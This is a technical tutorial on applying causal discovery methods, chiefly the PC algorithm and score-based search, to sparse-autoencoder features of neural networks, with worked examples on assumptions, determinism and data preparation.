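# Alternatives to the PC algorithm for causal discovery over learned neural features, and how to choose among them

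## Neural features, causal graphs and the PC algorithm

Causal discovery is the part of statistics that tries to work out from data which variables influence others. The result is usually a graph with one node per variable and one arrow per direct influence. Researchers in medicine and genetics rely on it where experiments are too slow, too expensive or unethical. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, can now use it too, because they can break a network's internal state into thousands of separate features and want to know which features influence others.

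The best-known method for learning such a graph is the PC algorithm, named after the first names of Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, who introduced it in 1991. It deletes the edge between two variables when it finds that they become statistically independent once other variables are known. Its guarantees rest on assumptions that statisticians developed for subjects such as patients and genes, and neural networks are different enough that each assumption needs checking.

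### Reading features off a network

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. The entries of this vector, called neurons, rarely correspond to anything a person can name. A neural feature is any quantity that a researcher computes from activations and treats as one variable. Researchers now usually get these features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network trained to reconstruct the language model's activation vectors.

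An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature activations f(x), and the decoder rebuilds x from that list. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W and the vectors b. The function σ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Entry i of f(x) is the activation of feature i, and column i of W_dec is the direction that feature adds to the rebuilt vector. A list of activations longer than x could rebuild x perfectly in endless ways, nearly all of them meaningless, so training must also encourage sparsity, which means that few features are active at once. *Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs to discover unknowns, describes two ways to do this. One adds a penalty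 on the summed size of the activations (an L1 penalty). The other, TopK, keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

The rebuilt vector does not match the original exactly. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the activation vector as a sum with an explicit remainder:

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i and ε(x) is the reconstruction error. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small language model, with 64 times as many features as the activation vector has entries, and the error still accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance. Crowdworkers rated the features as significantly more interpretable than neurons, which is the main reason for wanting them as nodes. But later layers read the whole of x, error included, so whatever sits in ε(x) can influence later features without being a feature itself.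 Marks and colleagues deal with this by giving the error terms their own nodes.

To get data for a causal graph, a researcher runs the network over many texts and records the feature activations in a table, with a column for each feature and a row for each observation. The researcher must choose what counts as one observation. Giving every token its own row produces many rows, but tokens from the same prompt share their context, so they are far from the independent draws that standard tests assume. A million rows from a thousand prompts therefore hold much less information than a million independent rows would. Attention also moves information between tokens, so a feature on the fifth token can drive a feature on the ninth, which puts cause and effect in different rows.

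Using one row per prompt reduces those problems, but the researcher has to summarize each feature's values as a single number, such as the maximum or the value on the last token. If the prompts follow a fixed template, the table can instead have a column for each feature at each position. Marks and colleagues' graphs use these feature-position pairs as nodes. In any of these tables, a typical SAE column has a spike at zero and a tail of positive values, so its distribution is far from Gaussian.

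### Causal graphs

*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) defines a structural causal model as a set of assignments Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ), one per variable. PAᵢ denotes the parents, or direct causes, of Xᵢ, and Uᵢ is a noise term for everything else that affects it. The sign := marks a one-way relation in which the right-hand side produces the left, so a rearranged equation would not describe the mechanism.

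A model with three features, one in each of three successive layers, is small enough to work through by hand:

A has variance 1

B = 2A + U

C = A + 0.5B + V

In the noisy version, U and V are independent of A and of each other, and each has variance 1. In the noiseless version, U = 0, so B is a deterministic function of A. A and the noise terms are Gaussian with mean zero to keep the arithmetic simple.

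The graph of this model has the arrows A → B, A → C and B → C. It is a directed acyclic graph (DAG) because its edges are arrows and no path along them leads back to its start. Adding an arrow C → A would create a cycle, so the graph would no longer be a DAG.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and lets everything downstream recompute. In the graph, this removes all arrows into the variable. Observing a value of B and setting B to that value can give different averages for C. Across rows where B is 3, C averages 2.7, because a high B is evidence of a high A, which also raises C. If a researcher forces B to 3, A does not change and C averages only 1.5. The direct effect of A on C, with B held fixed, is 1 per unit, while the total effect, which includes the route through B, is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.

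A rule called d-separation links a graph to a table of data. A path between two variables is any chain of edges joining them, whichever way the arrows point. A variable on the path is a collider if both of its arrows on that path point into it. A set S of variables blocks the path if S contains a non-collider on it, or if the path has a collider that is not in S and has no descendants in S. S d-separates X and Y if it blocks every path between them. For example, in the graph X → Z → Y, the set {Z} d-separates X and Y.

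Colliders work the other way round. In X → Z ← Y, X and Y start out separated, and conditioning on Z connects them. For example, if Z fires on text that is either French or about food, the two properties may be unrelated in the corpus, but among the tokens where Z fires, learning that the text is not French tells us it is about food.

The causal Markov condition assumes that every d-separation in the graph corresponds to a conditional independence in the data. In the chain X → Z → Y, X carries no further information about Y once Z is known. Equivalently, each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen point out that any structural causal model without loops and with independent noise terms satisfies the condition.

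Causal faithfulness is the converse condition, that every conditional independence in the data comes from a d-separation in the graph. Flipping one sign in the example, so that C = −A + 0.5B + V, violates it. The direct effect of A on C is then −1 and the effect through B is +1. These cancel, leaving C = 0.5U + V, so A and C are independent despite the arrow between them.

Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008), in *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm*, note that such distributions have measure zero among all those that fit a given graph, so a randomly chosen set of coefficients would almost never produce one. That is thinner comfort for a network, whose coefficients come from training. It also doesn't cover near-cancellations, which a finite sample cannot tell from exact ones; Kalisch and Bühlmann need a separate assumption to keep the non-zero partial correlations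 away from zero. (Interpretability researchers also use "faithfulness" for how much of a model's behaviour a selected part of it reproduces. This is circuit faithfulness, and it has nothing to do with the causal kind.)

Causal sufficiency is the assumption that no common cause of two measured variables is missing from the table. Deleting column A from the example violates it, since A causes both B and C. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, show the typical error, which is an edge between two variables that share a hidden cause but don't influence each other. The assumption looks doubtful for SAE features, because their reconstruction error means they leave out part of the model's activations, which may include common causes.

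Even under all of these assumptions, independences do not determine the direction of every edge. The graphs X → Z → Y, X ← Z ← Y and X ← Z → Y all imply only that X and Y are independent given Z. They form a Markov equivalence class, a set of DAGs that no independence test can tell apart. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl showed in 1990 that two DAGs are equivalent exactly when they have the same skeleton (the edges without arrowheads) and the same v-structures, which are colliders whose two parents have no edge between them. The most that PC can recover is a completed partially directed acyclic graph (CPDAG), which represents the whole class. It has an arrow where all members agree on the direction and a plain line where they differ, so the three graphs above become X – Z – Y.

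### The steps of PC

PC starts with the complete undirected graph, which has a line between every pair of variables, and removes lines in rounds. In round zero it tests each pair for unconditional independence. In round one it retests each pair that still has a line, conditioning on one neighbour of either variable at a time. In round two it conditions on two neighbours, and so on. As soon as X and Y test as independent given some set S, PC deletes their line and stores S as the pair's separating set. It stops when no variable has enough neighbours left to fill a set of the next size.

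PC is practical because it searches only among neighbours, whereas the simplest older procedures tried every subset of the remaining variables. The Markov condition makes this restriction safe. Suppose X and Y have no edge between them in the true graph. Because the graph has no loops, at least one of them is not a descendant of the other. Say X is not a descendant of Y. Then X and Y are independent given the parents of Y. PC never deletes the edges between Y and its parents as long as its tests are right, so those parents stay among the neighbours it searches.

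With Gaussian data the standard test uses the partial correlation, which is the correlation left between X and Y after a linear regression of both on the variables in S. For a single conditioning variable Z it is

ρ(XY|Z) = (ρ(XY) − ρ(XZ)ρ(YZ)) / √((1 − ρ(XZ)²)(1 − ρ(YZ)²))

Fisher's transform converts ρ to z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)). With N rows and |S| conditioning variables, PC keeps the edge if √(N − |S| − 3) · |z| exceeds a threshold, which is 1.96 at the 5 percent significance level. Otherwise it treats the pair as independent and deletes the edge. Too little data therefore makes PC delete true edges, while falsely rejecting independence leaves a spurious edge in place. Either error can also cause PC to get the direction of other edges wrong later. Averin and colleagues call the accuracy of these tests arguably the most fragile of PC's assumptions in practice, because it depends on the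 analyst's choice of test, significance level and sample size, whereas the Markov and faithfulness conditions are properties of the process that generated the data.

The original PC algorithm's result can depend on the order of the columns, because deleting an edge early in a round changes which neighbours are available for later tests. The PC-stable variant removes this dependence by updating the lists of neighbours only at the end of each round.

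PC next adds arrows by looking at every triple X – Z – Y in which X and Y have no edge between them. If Z were a non-collider, every set that separates X from Y would have to contain it. So if Z is absent from the stored separating set, PC draws X → Z ← Y. In the cancelling example, PC finds A and C independent in round zero and deletes their edge with an empty separating set. Because B is not in that set, PC returns A → B ← C. The coincidental cancellation has therefore led PC to remove one true edge and reverse another.

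After the colliders, PC extends the arrows by rules that Meek (2013), in *Causal inference and causal explanation with background knowledge*, proved correct in a paper that first appeared in 1995. Each rule directs a line because the opposite direction would create either a loop or a collider that the tests did not find:

- If X → Y and Y – W, and X and W have no edge between them, draw Y → W. The reverse would make Y a new collider.
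- If X → Y → W and X – W, draw X → W. The reverse would close a loop.
- If X – W, X – Y → W and X – Z → W, and Y and Z have no edge between them, draw X → W. The reverse would force both Y and Z to point into X, another new collider.

Meek also proved that these three rules are complete, meaning that any edge they leave undirected points one way in some member of the equivalence class and the other way in another. A fourth rule is needed only if the researcher already knows the direction of some edges.

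### What PC costs

Nearly all of the cost lies in the removal of lines. Let p be the number of variables and d the largest number of neighbours that any variable has in the true graph. There are p(p − 1) ordered pairs, and for each of them PC may have to try every conditioning set of up to d of the other p − 2 variables. The number of tests is therefore at most

p(p − 1) × Σ (p − 2 choose k), summed over k from 0 to d

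*Structure Learning of Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2011) gives a slightly looser bound of the same form. With 100 variables, the worst-case limit is about 1 million tests for d = 1, 48 million for d = 2 and 1.6 billion for d = 3. Kalisch and Bühlmann say such bounds may be very loose, and report that PC can still handle fairly dense graphs in which some variables have up to 30 neighbours.

Hubs are still a problem. Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery*, tried PC on simulated gene-expression data with 100 genes, some with very many neighbours, and found the running time prohibitive. On random graphs with 50 nodes, PC was accurate when the graph was sparse but much less so when it was dense. Faster hardware can greatly reduce the running time, but it doesn't change how that time grows with d. Zarebavani,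 Jafarinejad and colleagues (2019), in *cuPC*, ran PC-stable on a graphics processor and cut one of their hardest cases from more than 11 hours to about 4 seconds.

Franquesa Monés and colleagues also proved that any method using only independence tests needs at least 2^s − s − 1 of them to confirm the right equivalence class. Here s is the size of the largest group of variables in the CPDAG that are all joined to one another by undirected lines. The number of tests their own algorithm needs is exponential in s instead of d, and s is often far smaller.

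For SAE features, the number of variables p is the more immediate obstacle. A dictionary 64 times as long as a 512-entry activation vector has 32,768 features, so round zero alone would take about 537 million tests. Researchers therefore have to drop features before running PC, and any dropped feature could be a hidden common cause of two that remain.

### PC on the three noisy features

In the noisy example, the variances of A, B and C are 1, 5 and 5.25. The covariances are 2 between A and B, 2 between A and C, and 4.5 between B and C. Three variables allow six distinct tests, and PC runs all of them. The last column below gives the test statistic for 1,000 rows whose sample correlations equal the true ones.

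| Pair | Given | Correlation | Statistic (threshold 1.96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | nothing | 0.89 | 46 |
| A, C | nothing | 0.87 | 42 |
| B, C | nothing | 0.88 | 43 |
| A, B | C | 0.55 | 19 |
| A, C | B | 0.41 | 14 |
| B, C | A | 0.45 | 15 |

None of the six test results is close to independence, so PC removes no edges. Without a triple that has a missing edge, PC can't identify a collider, so Meek's rules have no arrows to extend and PC returns an undirected triangle.

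All the assumptions hold here, and the triangle PC returns is the true CPDAG. It represents six DAGs, one for each way of ordering three variables, and more data would not narrow them down. The researcher already knew that the features lie in successive layers, which is enough to identify one of the six, but PC as described does not use this information. On the noiseless version, PC does worse, getting the edges themselves wrong.

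The alternatives to PC differ mainly in what they use instead of independence tests. Score-based search scores each candidate graph by how well it fits the data, minus a penalty for complexity, and looks for the graph with the best score. Continuous optimisation treats the graph as a matrix of edge weights and fits it by gradient descent, with a penalty or constraint that rules out loops. Regression along the network's known order takes the direction of every edge from the layers and its strength from regression coefficients or the network's own weights. Where the direction is unknown, some methods infer it from asymmetries in the noise left after regression. Where causes may be hidden, FCI, a relative of PC, keeps the independence tests but drops the assumption of causal sufficiency, and marks the edges that a hidden cause might explain. Direct intervention, which is far easier on a network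 than on a patient, changes a feature during the forward pass and measures the effects downstream.

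## Deciding which graph is wanted and whether PC can find it

Before choosing among these methods, a researcher has to decide what an arrow should mean. Suppose one feature fires on text about storms and another on text about delayed flights. In a model graph, which describes the network's own computation, an arrow from storm to delay means that the network uses its storm feature to compute its delay feature, so switching off the storm feature would weaken the delay feature. In a data graph, which describes the things the features respond to, in the world or in text, the same arrow means that storms delay flights.

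### One table, two graphs

The model graph and the data graph can point in opposite directions. Given the sentence "the plane left six hours late", a network may activate a delay feature in an early layer and use it to infer a storm in a later one. The edge is then delay → storm in the model graph but storm → delay in the data graph. In the table of activations, either graph would appear as two columns that tend to be high together.

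Two features of the same layer and token can be strongly dependent even though the model graph has no edge between them. The encoder computes both from the same activation vector, so neither can influence the other during the forward pass. Features of one layer also can't act on each other across tokens, because attention reads from the layer below. They are dependent because the same earlier computations feed both, and because some topics tend to come up together. Adding feature i's direction to the activation vector and running the encoder again may well change feature j, but only because the dictionary's directions overlap. An arrow between two such features can be a claim about the data, but it would be a mistake in the model graph.

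In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) looked for which features interact during reasoning, and in what order. They averaged the layer-12 activations of GPT-2 Medium over each prompt, trained an SAE with 256 features on the averages, and fitted a DAG to the 64 features that were active most often. Their three graphs, one for each set of reasoning questions, have between 226 and 260 arrows. None of these arrows can be a step in the network's computation, because all the features come from one layer.

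Their validation doesn't settle the matter either, because it never intervenes on GPT-2. It sets a feature to zero in the fitted linear equations and computes how their predictions change, which doesn't test whether GPT-2 behaves the same way. The change in feature j is the activation of feature i times the fitted weight from i to j, so a feature's "effect" is its summed activation times the average weight of its outgoing arrows. Features with many outgoing arrows scored 5.65 times as high as random features on average, but Meherab and colleagues note that many random features had no outgoing arrows.

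In an image generator, the graph of the computation and the graph of the concepts can point in opposite directions. *Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applied causal discovery, with PC as an example of a suitable algorithm, to SAE features of Stable Diffusion, which turns noise into an image over a series of timesteps. The features came from an early, noisy step, a middle one and a late one. Early features tend to cover whole objects, such as a cat's face, and late ones cover details, such as its eyes. The early step comes first in the computation, so influence runs from face to eyes. In the theory the paper proposes for the concepts themselves, the arrows run from parts to wholes. Wheels, frame and handlebars cause "bicycle", which picks out a coherent arrangement of them. Both directions are legitimate, but somebody who wants to know what to edit in the generator needs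 the early step's effect on the later ones.

| | Model graph | Data graph |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of X → Y | Changing feature X inside the network changes feature Y | The thing X responds to influences the thing Y responds to |
| Experiment that would test it | Set X during the forward pass and recompute | Change the thing itself, in the world or in how people write |
| Arrows within one layer | Impossible | Possible |
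| Order known in advance | Layers and token positions | Nothing from the network |

The data graph is also hard to recover because features are imperfect detectors. If storms cause both delays and power cuts, then delays and power cuts are independent once we know whether there was a storm. But if the storm feature misses a third of storms, conditioning on it leaves some of the dependence in place, and PC will draw an edge between delays and power cuts.

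### Saying exactly what an edge claims

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that any claim about a network's internals should name its estimand (the exact quantity that would answer the question), its intervention class (the manipulations the claim is about) and its equivalence class (the explanations the evidence cannot tell apart). A claim about one edge of a model graph might read, "Setting feature 12 of layer 4 to zero on the last token lowers feature 80 of layer 9 by 0.3 on average, over English news prompts, with everything else free to respond." A claim about a PC graph would instead need to name the columns, the assumptions and the CPDAG.

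The argument relies on Pearl's ladder of causation, which has associations on the lowest rung, the effects of interventions on the next, and counterfactuals about a single case at the top. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. If two activations are correlated, one may cause the other or a common cause may drive both, and Joshi and colleagues note that an intervention can distinguish these cases but a correlation can't. A table of activations is evidence from the lowest rung, so PC can infer causal arrows from it only by assuming the Markov condition, faithfulness and sufficiency, and trust in the arrows depends on trust in those assumptions.

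A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The figure depends on how literally one takes verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which the study mapped to rungs of the causal ladder. The study attributes the mismatch more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

They also respond to a rival view, which they attribute to Neel Nanda and colleagues, that interpretability results should be judged by whether they help with well-chosen practical tasks. They reply that success on such a task carries over to new situations only if it rules out other explanations that would do as well on the task but fail elsewhere. A feature graph needs the full specification if it is offered as an account of how the model works, but I would not insist on it when the graph is just a shortlist of features to steer, since the steering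 will be tested anyway.

### How weak an effect still counts

The definition of an edge in a model graph also needs a minimum effect size, for example that intervening on the source must move the target by at least 5 percent of the target's standard deviation. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, observes that intervening on a single neuron reveals a causal link to every neuron downstream, which only reproduces the network's architecture. SAE features reduce this problem a little, because a feature that is off both before and after an intervention has not changed. Over enough varied prompts, though, few pairs of features are likely to keep an effect of exactly zero, so without a threshold the graph would probably not be sparse.

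Bleher uses such a threshold, scaled to the target neuron, but intervenes in an unusual way. The method changes the network's input until a chosen group of neurons switches off, and records which other neurons change too. In a small hand-built classifier, this gave edges in both directions between neurons in the first hidden layer and the neuron they feed in the second, because changing the input changes both. The result is closer to a map of which neurons vary together than to a model graph. Randomly initialised networks also gave structures of similar size to trained ones, so a large, intricate graph is not evidence that training produced it.

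PC tests whether a dependence is exactly zero and sets no minimum strength. The smallest partial correlation that counts as statistically significant shrinks as rows are added, from about 0.06 with 1,000 rows to about 0.002 with a million. If weak effects are everywhere, collecting more data makes the graph denser. A simple remedy is to require a minimum partial correlation as well as statistical significance, and to choose that minimum before looking at the graph.

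### Determinism

The forward pass adds no noise, so the input text determines every feature, and all the variation in a table of activations comes from the choice of text. Statisticians built causal discovery for variables such as blood pressure, where each measurement has some independent variation, and faithfulness fails without that variation.

For instance, setting B's noise U to 0 in the three-feature example makes B exactly 2A. C still has its own noise V, and the true graph still has all three arrows.

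| Pair | Given | Correlation | PC's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | nothing | 1 | keep |
| A, C | nothing | 0.89 | keep |
| B, C | nothing | 0.89 | keep |
| B, C | A | none, since B is now a constant | delete |
| A, C | B | none, since A is now a constant | delete |
| A, B | C | 1 | keep |

Once A is known, B can't vary, and a constant is independent of everything. So B is independent of C given A, and by the same reasoning A is independent of C given B. PC deletes both edges and returns A – B with C on its own. This is worse than the loss of one arrow: the graph implies that C is unrelated to A, although they have a correlation of 0.89 and PC itself found them dependent in round zero. (On a computer the result may be stranger still. The partial correlation formula gives 0/0 here, so the software will either stop with an error or test a number made of rounding noise.)

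Li, Dai and colleagues (2024) state in *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* that deterministic relations always violate faithfulness. Their example is a chain X → Y → Z in which Y is a function of X. Y is constant given X, so Y and Z are independent given X despite the arrow between them. They summarise earlier work by Clark Glymour, who identified two ways this can happen. The conditioning set may determine one of the two variables being tested, as in the chain, or it may determine another set that separates them. The second case also causes errors, because PC stores the conditioning set as the separating set and uses it to direct arrows. Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2021) explain in *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* that d-separation still gives correct independences in such a system, but no longer gives all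 of them. PC treats the extra independences as missing edges.

Nearly exact relations can also cause trouble. If U has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, instead of the 1 in the noisy version, the partial correlation of B and C given A falls to 0.05, and so does that of A and C given B. With 1,000 rows, the test statistic is about 1.6, below the threshold of 1.96, so PC isolates C again. The expected statistic would reach the threshold at roughly 1,550 independent rows, or about 154,000 if the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01.

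Li and colleagues detect such relations by testing, for each variable, whether all the others together determine it. One way to do this is to predict each column from the rest and check the error on held-out prompts. In the example with noise of 0.1, A alone predicts 99.75 percent of the variance of B, which is a clear warning. Linear regression will miss a feature that is an exact but nonlinear function of others, so the check is worth repeating with a flexible method such as boosted decision trees. Another quick check is to list the pairs that were dependent in round zero but have no path between them in PC's final graph. If the tests are sound, there should be almost none.

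### Too many features or too few

The obvious way to avoid determinism is to leave most features out of the table. The omitted layer 4 features still influence layer 5, but PC treats their contribution as noise, so its tests begin to work again.

That noise is not independent. An omitted feature in layer 4 usually influences many features in layer 5, so it is a hidden common cause of them, and PC adds false edges between them. Adding the omitted feature to the table removes this confounding and also brings the layer 5 features closer to being exact functions of the other columns. A table with every layer 4 feature for every token that attention can reach, plus the error nodes that Marks and colleagues add, has no hidden causes from that layer and determines layer 5 completely.

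So PC loses true edges when there are too many features and gains false ones when there are too few, and I know of no number that is guaranteed to avoid both. Yang and colleagues prove that the causal structure can be recovered even with both deterministic relations and hidden common causes, provided that the equations are linear and the independent sources driving the system can be recovered from the data. Every effect must also contain at least one source that its direct cause lacks, which rules out a feature that simply copies an earlier one. Their setting, in which a few sources drive many variables, resembles a network whose thousands of features all respond to one text, except that the network isn't linear.

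For a model graph, the researcher can avoid the dilemma because they know the order of the layers and can intervene. For a data graph, they usually can't, and have to choose the error that does less harm. Li and colleagues' score-based search can handle exact relations, and FCI allows for hidden causes, but both still require careful choice of features.

### Dependences that come from the SAE

Some dependences in the table come from the SAE itself rather than from the network or the text. A TopK encoder keeps only the K strongest features, so whether one feature stays on depends on all the others. With two features and K = 1, one is on exactly when the other is off, so their on/off values have a correlation of −1 even if their scores were unrelated before the selection. PC will report an edge between them, and conditioning on either feature determines whether the other is on.

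In a realistic dictionary the effect on a typical pair is far smaller. In the SAE that Meherab and colleagues trained, exactly 13 of 256 features are on for every input. If all 256 features were interchangeable, this constraint would give each pair a correlation of −1/255, or about −0.004, which is too small to detect with 1,000 rows but detectable with a million. The competition matters most between features that are often close to the cut-off on the same texts, since a small rise in one then pushes out the other. Recomputing the dependence from the encoder's scores before TopK selection can reveal this effect. A negative dependence that appears only after TopK comes from the competition.

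The choice of K can change the whole graph. Kong and colleagues varied the sparsity of their SAE at the middle timestep while keeping the image generator the same. Weak sparsity produced a dense graph that was hard to read, and very strong sparsity produced one too sparse to account for the cat's face. They took the readable graph in between as support for their theory, but readability is a weak criterion. Anyone who reports such a graph should show it for several values of K.

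Near-duplicate features cause the same failure as the noiseless example. Suppose features D1 and D2 fire on almost the same tokens and both influence E. D2 hardly varies once D1 is known, so PC finds D2 and E independent given D1. It likewise finds D1 and E independent given D2, so E ends up with no link to either. An SAE can create duplicates by splitting one concept into two nearly identical features. Duplicates also arise across layers, because each layer of a language model adds to the activation vector it receives and leaves much of that vector's content unchanged. Checking for correlations above about 0.95 between columns will catch most duplicates. For features of the same SAE, checking for decoder directions that point almost the same way will also catch most of them.

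In the extreme case where two variables in a linear system determine each other, Yang and colleagues note that nothing in the data shows which is the cause. If the variables are copies of a feature in successive layers, the direction follows from the layer order.

The usual repair is to merge duplicates into one column, but the merged column can lose the part of the group that carries the causal link. This can happen with an average or with the first principal component (the single direction along which the group varies most). For example, if a later feature responds to the difference between D1 and D2, their average omits that difference. In *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation*, Ninad, Wahl and colleagues (2025) study groups of closely related variables, such as sea temperatures at neighbouring points of the Pacific. They prefer to test all the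 members of each group together when there are enough data for tests with so many dimensions. With SAE features, a middle course is to merge only within a layer, because merging a feature with its copy in the next layer would erase a genuine arrow of the model graph, and then to check whether the members of each group have similar correlations with everything outside it.

### Columns that are mostly zero

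The partial correlation test assumes Gaussian data, so the spike at zero in a typical SAE column causes two errors. One is that the correlation depends on the few rows where both features are on, so it varies much more from sample to sample than the test's formula allows for.

The other concerns conditioning. Partial correlation removes only the linear effect of the conditioning variable Z, but a ReLU feature responds to Z nonlinearly. For example, if Z is a standard Gaussian variable and a feature equals max(0, Z − 1), a linear regression on Z explains only 37 percent of the feature's variance. A second feature that responds to Z in the same way has the same nonlinear part in its residual, so the two remain correlated after the regression, even if Z is all they have in common. PC then keeps an edge that it should delete.

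A researcher can code each feature as on or off and use a test for counts, such as chi-squared. This avoids assuming a shape for the distribution of feature values, but it needs a very large number of rows. Two unrelated features that are each on for 1 percent of tokens will both be on in about 10 rows out of 100,000. If the test also conditions on a third such feature, the expected number of rows with all three on is 0.1. With so few rows where the features are on together, PC would delete many true edges. Kernel tests compare whole distributions without assuming a particular shape, so they don't need this coding, but the running time of their basic form grows with the cube of the number of rows.

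Geneticists have a similar problem, since a gene that is active in a cell may show up as zero because the instrument missed it. *Gene Regulatory Network Inference in the Presence of Dropouts* (2024) removes zeros separately for each test. This procedure can be added to existing discovery methods and, given enough data, leads to the right answer under mild assumptions about how the zeros arise. The paper acknowledges that it loses data. The loss would be severe here, because if two unrelated features are each active on 2 percent of rows, both are active on only 400 rows in a million. Unlike a missed gene reading, an SAE's zero is also usually the encoder's real output, so removing zeros changes the question to what happens on tokens where the features are active. *Directed Graphical Models and Causal Discovery for Zero-Inflated Data* (2020) instead builds the spike at zero into the model.

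For SAE features, the simplest option is often to use the encoder's scores before ReLU or TopK sets any to zero. These scores vary continuously and suit standard tests far better. However, the tests then also use negative scores, which have no effect on the rebuilt activation vector.

### Rows that are not independent

A researcher can estimate how much the dependence between tokens of one prompt distorts PC's tests by using a standard formula from survey sampling, which divides the number of rows by 1 + (m − 1)r to give the equivalent number of independent rows. Here m is the number of tokens per prompt, and r is the correlation between tokens of one prompt in the quantity under test. When PC tests a correlation, that quantity is the product of the two standardised features. With 1,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each and r = 0.05, the million rows are equivalent to about 19,600 independent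 ones. If PC uses the full million in its formula, the test statistic for an unrelated pair has about seven times the standard deviation it should, and around 78 percent of such pairs exceed the 1.96 threshold.

One can see how bad this is in a given table by cutting the prompts to equal length, then shuffling one feature's values between prompts while keeping each prompt's values together and in order. This destroys any real relation between that feature and the others but preserves the similarity within prompts. If far more than 5 percent of the shuffled pairs test as dependent, the test is treating rows as independent when they aren't.

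Shared context is also a hidden common cause. For example, a French prompt raises the activation of every feature that responds to French. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge, 2023) addresses this problem in river data, where each catchment has its own altitude and vegetation, which may be unrecorded. It adds a variable that labels the dataset, because conditioning on the label removes the influence of anything constant within that dataset. If each prompt is treated as a dataset and the tests are linear, this amounts to subtracting each feature's average over the prompt from its value on every token.

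The correction does not account for hidden causes that change from token to token, and it removes any feature that stays constant within a prompt, which might be the feature of interest. The label also determines everything that is constant within a prompt, so using it carelessly brings back the determinism problem. For this reason, Günther and colleagues are careful to keep the label and the recorded context variables apart in their tests.

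### What faster hardware can and can't fix

Running PC on a graphics processor solves only the problem of running time. The version by Zarebavani and colleagues still assumes that the data follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, so its test is unsuitable for sparse activations. It also doesn't restore edges that determinism has removed, or find common causes that are missing from the table.

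Running more tests also produces more false dependences. At the 5 percent level, the 537 million tests of round zero on a full dictionary would produce up to 27 million. Later rounds delete many of these, but every false edge that remains adds a neighbour to two variables and so adds conditioning sets to try. Even 200 features have 19,900 pairs, enough for almost 1,000 false dependences. A stricter significance level reduces that number but also deletes more true edges that are weak.

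### Preparing the table

These steps apply to the other methods as well as to PC, and they come after the choice between model graph and data graph.

1. Fix the unit of observation. Use one row per prompt if there are enough prompts. For a model graph in which position matters, use a template with a column for each feature at each position. If every token has to be a row, base all error estimates on whole prompts.

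2. Select features for a stated reason, such as their relevance to one behaviour, and list what was left out. Drop constant columns, for which correlations are undefined; Meherab and colleagues had to treat one of their comparisons as merely qualitative because of them. Avoid selecting rows by whether a feature is on, since that conditions on a possible collider.

3. Look for duplicates and deterministic relations by predicting each column from the others. Merge duplicates within a layer or keep one from each group, and record which columns were merged.

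4. Decide on the scale. Partial correlation doesn't change when a column is multiplied by a constant, but methods that penalise large weights can give a different graph, so put all columns on a common scale before using those. For features with a few very large values, a logarithm of one plus the activation keeps those rows from dominating.

5. Choose the independence test by trying it on pairs whose answer is known. Shuffled columns should test as independent at about the nominal rate. Then simulate features that share a single cause, with as many zeros as the real ones, and check that conditioning on the cause separates them. Set the minimum strength of an edge at this point.

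6. Hold out whole prompts, never single tokens. Choose features and settings on one set of prompts, learn the graph on another, and keep a third for checking it. Meherab and colleagues used the same 300 examples per dataset to train the SAE, fit the graph and compute its score, which leaves open how much of the graph would survive on new text.

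## Searching for the best-scoring graph

PC decides on one edge at a time, so one misleading test can delete an edge that the rest of the data supports. Score-based search instead compares whole graphs by how well they fit the data, minus a penalty for complexity. Ten variables already allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ DAGs, so scoring every graph is infeasible beyond a handful of variables, and the methods below differ mainly in how they search.

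### The BIC score

A score is decomposable if it is a sum of one term per variable, where each term depends only on that variable and its parents. Adding an arrow into a variable then changes only that variable's term, so the program can compare two similar graphs by recomputing only the terms that differ.

The usual choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Nazaret and Blei (2025), in *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search*, write it as

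S(G) = ln L(G) − (α/2) · k · ln n

where L(G) is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting model with graph G, k is the number of edges and n is the number of rows. The original criterion has α = 1, and a larger α gives sparser graphs. If every variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus Gaussian noise, the term for variable j is

s(j) = −(n/2) · [ln(2πvⱼ) + 1] − (α/2) · kⱼ · ln n

Here vⱼ is the residual variance of variable j, the variance left after regressing it on its parents, and kⱼ is the number of parents. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so the fit of the whole graph depends only on the product of the residual variances, and a smaller product means a better fit.

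In the true graph of the noisy three-feature example, B has the parent A, and C has the parents A and B. Each residual variance is 1, so their product is 1. If every arrow is reversed, C has no parents and keeps its full variance of 5.25, B has a residual variance of 1.143 after regression on C, and A has one of 0.167 after regression on both. The product is again 1. Both graphs have three edges, so their scores are equal, and the same holds for the other four orderings. BIC gives all DAGs in a Markov equivalence class the same score, a property called score equivalence, so it cannot direct the triangle any better than PC could.

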